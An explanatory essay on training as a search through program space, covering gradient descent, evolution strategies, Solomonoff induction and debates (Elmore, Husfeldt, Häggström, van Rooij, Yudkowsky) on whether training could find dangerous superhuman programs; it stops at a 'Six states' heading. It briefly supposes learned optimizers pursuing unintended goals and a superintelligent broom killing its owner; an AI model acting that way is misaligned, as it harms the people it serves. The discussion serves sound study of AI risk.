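# Training as a search through all possible programs, and the argument that it could find dangerous ones

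## Programs, weights and training as a search

Training a neural network means adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs score well on some task. Computer scientists often describe training as a search, because the network could become any one of an enormous number of programs and training is a procedure for finding one that scores well. Some writers on AI risk argue from this description that training could produce a capable and dangerous system before anyone understands it, since engineers choose the procedure and the score but nobody chooses the resulting program.

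### A network with fixed weights is a program

A program is a fixed set of instructions that turns inputs into outputs. For example, "multiply by 1.8, then add 32" is a program that converts degrees Celsius to degrees Fahrenheit. One of the simplest models in machine learning has the form y = a·x + b, where x is the input, y is the output, and a and b are numbers that can be set to any value. The model is the temperature program when a is 1.8 and b is 32, and it converts inches to centimetres when a is 2.54 and b is 0. These numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters, and every choice of weights gives a program.

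A neural network has more blanks, which are its weights. Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* (2021) describes a network with ten. It takes in three numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. It does this twice, with different weights, to get two sums, and replaces any negative sum with zero. Then it repeats these steps on the two resulting numbers to get two outputs. The first round uses six weights and the second uses four. A large language model does broadly this kind of arithmetic over many more rounds, with extra machinery to turn text into numbers and back again. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the same input gives the same output numbers. A chatbot's replies vary mainly because the software around the network picks each word at random, using those numbers to set the odds.

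The best-known statement of this view is the essay *Software 2.0* (2017) by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI. Program space is the set of all programs that a given language or network shape can express. A programmer who writes code by hand chooses one program from that space. A machine-learning engineer describes the behaviour the program should have, usually with examples, and chooses the shape of the network, which limits the search to part of program space. A computer then finds the weights. Karpathy still described the field this way in November 2025, writing that engineers specify an objective and "search the program space via gradient descent" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

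A network can cover a very large part of program space. Cotra cites a theorem that a big enough network, with the right weights, can represent virtually any function from one list of numbers to another. But a network of any particular size is limited in what it can compute in one pass from input to output.

### How many settings there are

Computers often store a weight in 16 bits, which allows $2^{16}$, or 65,536, different values. Two such weights allow about 4.3 billion settings. Cotra's ten weights allow $2^{160}$, a number with 49 digits. A trillion weights allow 2 to the power of 16 trillion settings, a number with about 4.8 trillion digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has roughly 80 digits. Kimi K3, an open model that Kimi (2026) announced, is even larger, with 2.8 trillion weights.

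Many settings of the weights compute the same function. Swapping the two middle sums in Cotra's network, along with the weights into and out of them, leaves every output unchanged. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) treats all the settings that compute one function as a single class, and *Model Merging* (2026) gives the number of duplicates that reordering creates. A layer of d units has d! orderings (d × (d−1) × … × 1), and the total is the product of these factorials over all the layers.

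Removing the duplicates created by reordering units barely shortens the count of possible settings. A plain network of 100 layers with 100,000 units each has roughly a trillion weights. The number of possible settings of those weights has 4.8 trillion digits, and the number of ways to reorder the units has about 46 million. Dividing the first number by the second removes only about a hundred-thousandth of its digits. Reordering is only one source of duplicates, though, so the number of different programs is at most the number of settings and may be far smaller. Anyone who argues from how common some kind of program is has to say whether they are counting settings or programs.

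### One step of gradient descent

The loss is a number that measures how badly a network does on its training task. A language model's loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly changing all the weights slightly, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

The two-weight model y = a·x + b can again illustrate a training step. Suppose there are two training examples, in which the input 1 should give 3 and the input 2 should give 5. If training starts from a = 1 and b = 0, the model outputs 1 and 2, so its errors are −2 and −3. The loss, measured as the average squared error, is (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5.

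The next thing to work out is how the loss would change if each weight rose a little while the other stayed where it was. Calculus gives a slope for each weight:

- for a, the average of 2 × error × input, which is (−4 − 12)/2 = −8
- for b, the average of 2 × error, which is (−4 − 6)/2 = −5

These two slopes together are the gradient. The −8 means that moving a from 1 to 1.01 would lower the loss by about 0.08. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.1, a rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and b rises from 0 to 0.5. The model now outputs 2.3 and 4.1, and the loss has dropped from 6.5 to 0.65. A second step, with new slopes of −2.5 and −1.6, gives a = 2.05, b = 0.66 and a loss of about 0.07. Further steps bring the weights closer to a = 2 and b = 1, where the loss is zero.

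Training produced the program "double it and add one" without anyone typing it in. Anyone can read this program off its two weights, but nobody can do the same for a network with a trillion weights. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what trained networks compute.

### Three ways to search

The simplest kind of search tries every possibility. In Cotra's tic-tac-toe example, an engineer lists every possible strategy, plays them all against one another, and keeps the one that wins most often. The engineer has to know what a legal strategy looks like, but not what a good one looks like. This method would also work for the two-weight model, because a computer can test all 4.3 billion settings. It would be impractical for Cotra's ten-weight network, which would take more than $10^{28}$ years to search at a trillion settings per second.

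A method that needs less computation is to make random changes and keep the ones that work. In one version, called evolution strategies, a computer makes many copies of a network, adds random noise to the weights of each copy, scores them all, and shifts the original's weights towards the noise that scored well. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small language model from scratch this way. With 1,048,576 noisy copies per round, the model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a network of the same depth and width that they trained by gradient descent. The two networks had different designs, so this is not a direct comparison of the training methods. The largest evolutionary run also used about 180 times as many processor hours as the gradient descent run, and the method did much worse with only two copies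 per round.

The main advantage of following a gradient over evolutionary search is that it gets similar guidance with far less computation. One backward pass through the network's arithmetic gives the slope for every weight at once, which Cotra compares to trying every possible direction at the same time. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions and with small enough noise, the average evolutionary update converges on the gradient as the number of weights grows. Following the gradient leaves nearly all of the space unvisited, because a run of a million steps passes through only a million settings of the weights.

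The starting point also matters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) started with language models that already worked, and improved models with billions of weights using only 30 noisy copies per round. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model with 7 billion weights improved from 31.2% correct to 66.8%, while the best of the standard reinforcement learning runs on the same model reached 55.1%.

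Surprisingly, 30 random directions are enough in a space with billions of dimensions. Gan and Isola (2026) offer an explanation in *Neural Thickets*. Guessing the weights of a large language model from scratch is hopeless, but they found that many settings close to a large trained network's weights do better on some particular task. The share of random changes that helped grew with the size of the model. They used this finding to develop a method that makes thousands of randomly changed copies of a trained model, keeps the best 50 or so, and has them vote on each answer. It mostly matched or beat standard methods that used the same amount of training computation.

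Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, give a reason to doubt that explanation. They added random numbers to the network's output scores instead of its weights, and did as well or better on most reasoning tasks. So the gains from voting may come more from variety among the answers than from better programs nearby. But Qiu and colleagues got their improvement without a vote among many versions, and their result still suggests that a search that would be hopeless from a random start can succeed from a network that earlier training has produced.

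### The search that leaves nothing out

Ray Solomonoff worked out an idealised version of the search in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction that considers every program and gives each one a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. (These weights express how much a program counts in the prediction. They have nothing to do with the numbers inside a network.) A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves it. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, write the total weight behind a string of data x as

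$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where U is a general-purpose computer, the sum runs over every program p that makes U print x and stop, and ℓ(p) is the length of p. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, gives a concrete reading: m(x) is the chance that a stream of random bits, fed into U, begins with a program that prints x.

Hutter and colleagues illustrate the idea with a string of one hundred 1s. Fair coin flips would produce it with probability about $10^{-30}$, the same as any other string of that length. But a short program can print it, and if that program took 30 bits, it alone would add about one in a billion to the string's probability, which is vastly more. The method therefore gives more weight to strings with patterns. To predict what comes next, it takes all the programs whose output matches the data so far and finds the continuation with the most total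 weight.

The guarantee applies when a computable random process generates the data. If the shortest description of that process takes K bits, the expected squared errors over an endless series of predictions add up to at most K × (ln 2)/2. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 347.

No computer can carry out the method exactly. Computing the sum requires identifying every program that eventually prints x and stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that prints x and stops. The total rises towards the true value, but some programs are always still running and may yet add to it, so nobody can tell how much of the sum is missing.

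A literal search through all possible programs would be Solomonoff induction, which explicitly favors short programs. Real training covers only the programs that one network architecture can express, and it follows a single path among them. Gradient descent also favors some programs over others, since many weight settings fit the same data and it ends up at one of them, but the training code doesn't specify which programs it favors.

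### The argument and its four claims

The campaigner Holly Elmore explains the argument in plain words in *AI is found, not designed*. People often ask her why anyone would program an AI to be dangerous. She answers that nobody programs these systems, and that engineers instead build the process that finds them. She asks the reader to imagine every possible setting of a brain. Most settings would not work at all, but a few might be highly capable. AI companies look for the capable ones by gradient descent, with human writing, music and images as a guide, and each new training run is a bigger search in a bigger space. The result is a set of weights that performs well, but Elmore concludes that developers do not learn what it can do just by finding it.

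Large training runs often end because the budget runs out, not because the search has reached a minimum, as Elmore says. She also calls natural selection basically the same process as gradient descent, but this is mathematically true only under simplifying assumptions that real evolution does not fully meet, such as an unchanging measure of fitness and vanishingly small mutations. More importantly, Elmore describes a search for whatever best matches human data. In his review of 2025, which Willison (2025) also quotes, Karpathy reports that training on automatically checked tasks, such as mathematics and code puzzles, had become a major new stage. In that stage, a program scores well by getting the answer right, whether or not it works the way a person would, so resemblance to humans is a weaker guide to what the search will find.

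Elmore's argument contains four separate claims:

- Existence: program space contains a program with some striking ability.
- Reachability: a training run with realistic data and computing power could find it.
- Danger: the program could do serious harm once people run it.
- Ignorance: the program may arrive before anyone understands what it can do.

None of these follows from the one above it. Suppose that a bank protects its accounts with a secret key of 256 random bits. A program that prints the key exists, and it is only one line long, but training will not reach it if the only score is whether a guess opens the accounts. A guess with 255 correct bits scores the same as a guess with none, so there is no slope to follow, and there are about $10^{77}$ keys to try.

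Suppose that an employee once pasted the key into several public web pages, and that those pages are in a language model's training text. Giving those characters a higher probability lowers the loss, so there is a slope to follow, and training may well produce a network that recites the key on request. If the bank has since retired the key, the program was reachable but is not dangerous in this respect. If the key still works, the program is dangerous, but the engineers may have spotted the pages and tested the network to confirm exactly what it can recite, in which case the claim of ignorance is false. All four claims hold only if the key still works and nobody has noticed that the network can recite it. Inspecting the network could not settle whether it is dangerous in this way, because that depends on whether the bank still accepts the key.

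Elmore's essay supports the four claims unevenly. For capable programs in general, existence and reachability need little defence, because training has already found many of them. Existence is the easiest claim to support. Some writers picture a Library of Turing that holds every possible program, which would include a dangerous one whether or not anyone could ever locate it. *Software 2.0* celebrates trained networks but agrees with Elmore on ignorance, conceding that engineers will often have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't.

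Elmore gives the least support to the claim that trained networks are dangerous. The argument is that nobody knows what such a network can do, but plenty of poorly understood things are harmless, so the argument needs a further premise. One candidate is that a strong enough search tends to produce learned optimizers, trained programs that themselves search for plans that score well on some goal, and that this goal may not be the one their designers intended.

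## The view that dangerous programs exist but cannot be found

Thore Husfeldt, a computer scientist who works on algorithms, centred his reply to *Superintelligence* (2014) on the point that a program can exist without anyone ever finding it. In that book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a machine much smarter than people could destroy humanity. Husfeldt's reply, *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing", 2015), grants two of the four claims in Elmore's argument. He thinks that a superhuman program exists, in the sense that some text would produce one if a computer ran it, and that it could be terribly dangerous even if it only carried out orders. His example comes from Goethe's story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom is told to fill a bathtub and will not stop. Husfeldt suggests that a superintelligent broom would have killed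 the apprentice and thrown his body into the tub, since a body is 70% water.

But Husfeldt denies that people need ever meet such a program, because he sees no good reason to expect that anyone will find it.

### The Library of Turing

Husfeldt borrowed his library from Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" (1941). The library in the story holds every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page and 80 characters to a line. The alphabet has 25 symbols, so there are $25^{1{,}312{,}000}$ books, a number with about 1.8 million digits. One book consists of nothing but the letter A and another contains *Hamlet*. Nearly all the rest are gibberish, and the librarians live in despair.

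The philosopher Daniel Dennett adapted the idea to biology in 1995. His Library of Mendel holds every possible sequence of DNA letters up to some great length, which the mathematician Olle Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, sets at ten billion. Dennett calls a number Vast if it is far larger than the number of particles in the observable universe, and a group of books Vanishing if it makes up only one part in a Vast number of the library. The sequences that code for a viable complex organism are Vast in number but a Vanishing part of the library. How long it takes to find one by drawing at random depends only on their share of the library. If one sequence in a trillion works, it takes about a trillion draws on average, however many working sequences there are.

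In Husfeldt's Library of Turing, the volumes contain text in the programming language Lisp, and every room has a computer to run it on. Most volumes do nothing useful, and many crash the machine. One near the entrance prints "Hello, world!", and the book beside it contains only "Etaoin shrdlu", which is not a program. A third holds Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitates conversation by turning the user's sentences into questions. Every algorithm is somewhere on the shelves, though the longest fill several volumes.

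One of these volumes, Husfeldt argues, describes Einstein's brain. He relies here on functionalism, the view that a mind consists in what a brain computes, so that a good enough simulation of a brain would be a mind too. If functionalism is true, some program answers every question just as Einstein would have. Husfeldt's sample requests are "What is 5 + 5?", "Do you like Brahms?" and "Prove the Riemann hypothesis!" (For a discussion of danger, functionalism is more than he needs. It is enough that a program could behave as Einstein did, whether or not it had a mind.)

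Husfeldt then argues that the library must contain a much cleverer, superhuman program, which is the monster of his title. Otherwise Einstein's brain would be close to the best reasoner that logic allows, and he finds it smug to suppose that evolution reached that limit in a few million generations.

### The cost of a blind search

It may seem that finding the monster only takes patience. A computer could run every volume in turn, and sooner or later it would come to the right one. Husfeldt considers this a fallacy, and he shows why with a very small program:

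`(print "Hello, world!")`

This program has 23 characters, and each could be any of the 128 characters that Lisp programmers use. Husfeldt imagines a computer that has done a billion operations a second since the Big Bang, 14 billion years ago. If it checked one text per operation, which is generous, it would have made about $4.4 \times 10^{26}$ checks. That is enough to cover all $128^{12}$ texts of 12 characters, but less than a fifth of the $128^{13}$, or about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$, texts of 13 characters. There are about $2.9 \times 10^{48}$ texts of 23 characters, and checking them all would take more than six billion trillion times the age of the universe.

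More computers hardly help, because each further character multiplies the work by 128. A million computers would get not quite three characters further than one. Husfeldt writes that before the search was over, the stars would go out or the supply of protons for building computers would run out. A program that simulates Einstein would also be vastly longer than 23 characters.

### What feedback changes

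As with the bank's secret key, the computer in this example learns nothing from a near miss.

Now suppose that the program is the combination of a lock, and that the lock clicks each time a character is right. The computer tries up to 128 characters in the first position, keeps the one that clicks and moves on to the next position. It needs at most 128 × 23 = 2,944 tries, which would take about three microseconds. A 24th character would multiply the number of tries in the blind search by 128, but it would add at most 128 tries to this search.

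Much sparser feedback can still be enough. If the lock clicks only after six correct characters in a row, each group of six takes up to $128^6$ tries, about 4.4 trillion, and the computer finds the whole program in under four hours. If it clicks only after 12, the search could take about 620 million years. The time depends mostly on the longest stretch without any sign of progress, and much less on the size of the library.

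Gradient descent has no such lock to guide it, because nobody knows the right weights in advance. The loss can fall without the weights getting closer to those of a brilliant program, and a series of improvements can end at a mediocre one. Still, every training step gives information about every weight. Whether Husfeldt is right therefore depends on whether improving some measurable score can lead to a superhuman program in small enough steps.

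### Husfeldt's reasons for doubt

Husfeldt accepts that a search can be guided. The human brain evolved by mutation and selection over hundreds of millions of years, in environments that rewarded thinking, so at least one path through the library of possible programs leads to a mind like Einstein's. But Husfeldt objects that nobody knows how to recognise such a path or follow it efficiently. Programmers could try to repeat evolution inside a computer, but they would have to simulate a whole competitive environment as well as the brains in it.

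His pessimism comes largely from his own field, computer science, where many problems sound easy but nobody can solve them quickly. In one of them, you are given a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and must label every letter true or false so that all the conditions hold. With 100 letters there are $2^{100}$ possible labelings, and every known method takes an astronomical amount of time on the worst lists, even though anyone can check a proposed answer in moments. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems with quickly checkable answers cannot be solved quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem with quickly checkable answers. For many hard problems, Husfeldt writes, a generation of serious research has produced nothing better than exhaustive search.

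Husfeldt also doubted the method that AI researchers were turning to. Researchers working on symbolic reasoning in the 1960s may have thought they were on the right path. If they were, he says, the field had since abandoned it for statistical methods such as machine learning, which do not aim to build models of thinking. In the English translation that Häggström quotes, Husfeldt writes that this trend "strikes me as an unlikely pathway".

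Husfeldt writes that he "may be wrong" and admits that he is betting the future of civilisation on the difficulty of a problem that he cannot even define. He compares the choice of whether to take Bostrom's worry seriously to Pascal's wager, and concludes that it may be wise to do so. He suggests research on how to state human values precisely enough for a machine and on how to verify what a program will do. Both seem worthwhile to him even if no dangerous program ever needs controlling.

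### Häggström's reply and the no free lunch theorems

Häggström agrees that the library contains a superhuman program and that blind search will never find it. He says that if the library had no structure, no other method could do better, so the program could not be found.

The no free lunch theorems make this precise. Suppose a hidden rule assigns yes or no to each of four inputs, so that there are 16 possible rules. A learner who has seen the answers for three inputs can rule out all but two rules, which give different answers for the fourth. If all 16 rules are equally likely, any way of guessing the fourth answer is right half the time. A learner who expects patterns will do well on the rules that have them and equally badly on the rest. The theorems also cover search. Averaged over all possible problems, every search method that avoids repeating itself does equally well, including blind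 search.

William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, tried to prove in his book *No Free Lunch* that Darwinian evolution is impossible. Häggström objects that the proof works only if the space of DNA sequences has no structure, and that Dembski hid this unreasonable assumption behind mathematics. A slightly altered copy of a working genome is far more likely to work than a random string of DNA letters. The space of programs has structure too, since otherwise nobody could write useful ones. A programmer can get a small part working, test it and build on it.

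Häggström notes that Husfeldt avoids Dembski's mistake, because Husfeldt admits that the library has structure and doubts only that people can use it well enough. Häggström's intuition is different. Like Husfeldt, he expects that P ≠ NP, but he sees no great obstacle in it, because people and evolution have both achieved a great deal without solving NP-hard problems quickly. Engineers can imitate evolution and also use their intelligence to make large jumps. In 2015 Häggström thought there was a good chance of superintelligence before the end of the century, and perhaps much sooner.

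Häggström has the stronger argument about hardness. A problem can be NP-hard because of its worst cases, while a search for a capable program has to succeed only once, on a case that may be much easier. One reader of his blog commented that choosing the weights of a neural network is itself a problem of the NP kind, yet engineers were already training useful networks in 2015. However, the success of evolution is weaker evidence than he suggests, because it shows that a search can get as far as the human brain but not that it can go further.

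Another reader offered a reason to think that it does. People who can follow mathematical proofs can in principle follow any proof, so there seems to be a general ability to reason. The reader inferred that a fairly short program could supply this ability, and that programmers could add layers to the program until they reached a dangerous one.

Häggström and Husfeldt also disagreed about simulating brains. Bostrom had written that once researchers could automatically simulate small pieces of brain tissue, the rest would be a matter of scaling, and Husfeldt had answered that scaling was the whole problem. Häggström saw no reason for the work to grow exponentially. He argued that simulating a brain is more like copying than searching, so a brain twice the size should take about twice the work, or at worst a few times as much.

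In the comments, Husfeldt agreed that he was not claiming exponential growth. He had chosen the passage as the most blatant example of Bostrom's indifference to scaling. But he argued that much slower growth could also make a simulation infeasible. If a brain has $10^9$ neurons and each one affects every other, a single step takes $10^{18}$ operations. At 100 steps a second, the simulation would need 100 billion computers that each do a billion operations a second. Someone pointed out that a neuron has only about a thousand connections, which cuts the number to 100,000 computers. Husfeldt conceded that he had no particular reason to assume that every neuron affects every other, and said he had only wanted to show that a task can be infeasible without being NP-hard.

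### An attempt to prove that learning cannot get there

Husfeldt had an intuition that the search was too hard. Nine years later, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offered a mathematical proof of a similar claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Like Husfeldt, they accept that the program exists, because they assume that human thinking is a form of computation and so some program behaves like a person. They describe making human-like AI as a search for such a program.

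Their argument features Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves as a person might slightly more often than chance:

$$p \ge c + \epsilon(n)$$

Here p is the probability that A responds as a person might to a situation drawn from the data, D. Chance, c, is the share of all possible behaviours that people might show in that situation, and n is the number of bits that describe it. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, and it may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If each situation has two possible behaviours and people would choose only one of them, chance is 50%. With 100-bit descriptions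 and a margin of 1/n², Ingenia's program has to be right only 50.01% of the time. The learning method is also allowed to fail on most attempts.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no method can meet even this standard in a realistic amount of time. Their proof starts from a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The solver can draw as many examples as needed, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no answer. The solver must then decide whether some short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, knowing that one of the two is true.

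A fast learning method would make the puzzle easy. The solver could run the method on some examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If the method failed again and again, the solver could conclude with high confidence that no perfect program existed. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that since nobody can solve the puzzle quickly, Ingenia cannot have a fast learning method. They conclude that systems made in the next few decades will be "decoys", which seem human only until someone tests them rigorously.

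Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error in van Rooij and colleagues' proof to a change in the meaning of D. D stands for human behaviour when they introduce Ingenia's task, but in the proof it stands for any source of examples that a computer can sample quickly, including the artificial ones in Hirahara's puzzle. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and useless on those puzzles, so the proof does not show that Ingenia's original task is impossible.

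Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out things that computers already do. It would "prove" that no method can learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, though neural networks have done so successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

This leaves the much weaker result that no fast method can learn every rule that a fast program can compute, which computer scientists already believed. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to learn from examples. But a problem that is hard in general can have easy cases. The puzzle about true and false letters has a fast solution whenever each condition mentions only two letters. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues uses no facts about human behaviour, so it can't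 show that human behaviour is a hard case.

Human behaviour has plenty of structure that a learner could use. For instance, human chess moves follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy connects this with the no free lunch theorems, which imply that no model is best on every problem but allow a good model of any particular computable function. Success depends on whether the learning method has a suitable inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some programs over others that fit the data equally well. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suits natural images.

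One possible repair is to point out that people can carry out algorithms by hand, including some whose results look random. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper to do so, and that the task may become much easier to learn if the data include the written steps. Without those steps, the task can become unnatural. For example, no learner could predict what someone will write while encrypting a message with a secret list of random numbers, but this is hardly an interesting limit on AI. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and nobody has described that behaviour precisely enough for a proof either way.

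Even a sound version of the theorem would have little bearing on whether training could find a dangerous program, because Ingenia's program has to do what people would do, while Husfeldt's monster only has to be capable. A program that beats every human at chess need not play the moves a human would, and a program that breaks into computers could use tricks that no person would think of.

### Machine learning since 2015

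In November 2026 machine learning helped fulfill the hardest of Husfeldt's three requests to a simulated Einstein, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is about a function closely tied to how often prime numbers occur. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found, in his words, "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. The proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, the people who develop and use Lean, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct. Dozens of them had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

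Alpöge writes that he chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Progress was quick. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt at the hypothesis, although an unreleased version of Claude had improved a longstanding result on the way. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that an OpenAI model settled another famous problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that, like the Riemann hypothesis, carried a million-dollar prize.

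Husfeldt's doubt about machine learning has not held up well. Claude comes from the statistical tradition that he thought unlikely to lead anywhere near the monster, and it helped do something that Einstein never did. Claude is not yet the monster as he defined it, which would have to be much smarter than the best human minds at every kind of thinking, including social skills and common sense. Van Rooij and colleagues can also say that a proof is not evidence of human-like behaviour. But they also wrote that the performance of such systems "cannot scale up", and that claim has fared much worse.

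The arithmetic showing that blind search would fail is still correct. Alpöge's proof is a text in the Library of Turing, because the library could be written in any Turing-complete language, including Lean. Even if each of the proof's 17 million lines held only one character, the number of possible texts of that length would have about 36 million digits. But training found a program that was good at mathematics, and Alpöge and that program then found the proof, guided by a simpler case and a great deal of existing mathematics. The number of useless texts was a poor guide to what a directed search would find, and critics make a similar objection to arguments that count dangerous programs.

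Husfeldt's argument is strongest where feedback is missing. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Training may also produce abilities that nobody can score, because it does not always need a score for the final task. Rewarding a weak model only for proving the Riemann hypothesis would have taught it nothing, because every attempt would have scored zero. Claude's skill had to come from training on other material, and it carried over. The bank's secret key is different, because practice on other keys does not help a model guess it, so training will not find a program that contains an unleaked key.

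## The view that nobody can say which programs exist

Husfeldt and Häggström agreed that a superhuman program exists, but argued about whether anyone could find it. In 2008, Yudkowsky had made a broader argument that people can say little about what the space of programs contains. People kept asking him what artificial intelligences would be like, and he called this a trick question. He argued that it makes sense to ask what humans are like because they all share one brain design, but "AI" covers every other possible kind of mind. He compared the term to a word for everything that isn't a duck.

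Yudkowsky drew a map of possible minds on which humanity is a tiny dot. The dot is surrounded by the minds people might turn into, and beyond those is a far bigger region of minds that have nothing to do with people. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, traces the idea of such a space to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman. He also equates minds with software, which makes the space of minds a region of program space.

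### The trillion-bit argument

Suppose we consider only minds that can be described in a trillion bits or fewer. There are about $2^{10^{12}}$ such descriptions, a number with about 301 billion digits. A single exception would make a claim about all of these minds, such as "every mind wants to survive", false, so by Yudkowsky's count the claim has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. By the same reasoning, the claim that at least one mind does not care about surviving has as many chances to be true.

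Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that the space contains "at least one mind with almost any kind of logically consistent property". Yudkowsky drew fairly modest advice from this, telling readers not to assume that all AIs will do something, or that none will, and to ask instead how a particular mind works and what follows from that.

The count is right, but it supports the argument only if programs have their properties independently of one another. If each of N programs had an independent chance p of having some property, the probability that none of them had it would be $(1-p)^N$. With N at $2^{10^{12}}$, this is practically zero even if p is one in a googol ($10^{100}$). But programs are not independent in this way, and one fact can rule out all of them. For example, Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will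 ever stop, so none of the $2^{10^{12}}$ programs counted here can do it.

Yudkowsky's wording allows for this case, because a perfect halting predictor is logically inconsistent, though it sounds consistent until one has seen the proof. Anyone who applies the argument to a new property first has to find out whether that property is possible, and this may be the hardest part.

A property can also be consistent but too demanding for any program in the space to have. Suppose someone flips a coin two trillion times and wants a program that prints the results. There are $2^{2 \times 10^{12}}$ possible results but only about $2^{10^{12}}$ programs, and each program prints at most one of them, so nearly all sequences of flips have no program in the space that prints them. Being a mind that is good at chemistry and indifferent to people seems a much less demanding requirement, and it would be strange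 if no program in the space met it. This is plausible because the requirement is modest, and the number of programs alone would not be enough to show it.

Proving that a program exists also does not help anyone find it, as Husfeldt's "Hello, world!" example showed. Gyges accepts that the 2008 passage may aim only to show what is possible in principle, and has used that style of proof too. Gyges objects to later writing that treats the size of the space of programs as evidence about what engineers will get, and considers this the kind of counting argument that creationists use.

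### A program that fits in a small table

Nobody has reliable intuitions about programs of a trillion bits. People also have poor intuitions about programs of 44 bits, and the clearest evidence comes from a game that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

The game uses Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. It is always in one of a few states. For each state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. The machine halts when it reaches a blank entry. Every machine starts in state A on a tape full of 0s. Of the machines with n states that eventually halt, the busy beaver runs for the most steps, and S(n) is the number of steps it takes.

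A machine with five states has ten entries in its table. Each entry can hold 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 different instructions or be blank, so there are $21^{10}$ machines, or about 16.7 trillion. This is the whole of the one that runs longest, as Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, give it:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
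| A | write 1, go right, enter B | write 1, go left, enter C |
| B | write 1, go right, enter C | write 1, go right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, go right, enter D | write 0, go left, enter E |
| D | write 1, go left, enter A | write 1, go left, stay in D |
| E | halt | write 0, go left, enter A |

The first four steps put four 1s in a row, and the next three erase two of them. The machine will halt if it ever reads a 0 in state E. Nothing in the table indicates whether or when that will happen. The machine halts after 47,176,870 steps, with 4,098 1s on the tape.

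Nobody could have guessed this from the values for smaller machines. S(1) to S(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107, but S(5) is about 440,000 times S(4). Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state champion in 1989. The machine that won a 1983 competition in Dortmund had run for 134,467 steps.

It took another 35 years to prove that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping. Someone had to show that every machine still running after 47,176,870 steps would run forever, which can't be shown just by running them. A machine known as Skelet #1 behaves chaotically for more than $5.4 \times 10^{51}$ steps and then settles into a pattern that repeats every 8,468,569,863 steps. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need more than ten trillion trillion times the age of the universe to reach that pattern. An online group of mostly amateur researchers completed the proof in 2024 and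 checked all of it with the proof assistant Coq.

Experts have been poor judges of which values of S could be proved. In 1963 Radó called the problem of finding S(4) "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published the answer twenty years later, but in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). Blanchard and colleagues quote both forecasts at the top of their paper and end its introduction with a similar one, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

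Champions are extreme by definition, though, and someone who guessed that an arbitrary five-state machine does something boring would usually be right. About 80% of the five-state machines that Blanchard and colleagues analysed end up repeating one pattern as they move along the tape. Running for a long time is also not much of an ability, since the champion only produces a tape with some 1s on it. Busy beavers show that people cannot guess the extremes of even a very small program space, but they are weak evidence about what is common in it.

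### Six states

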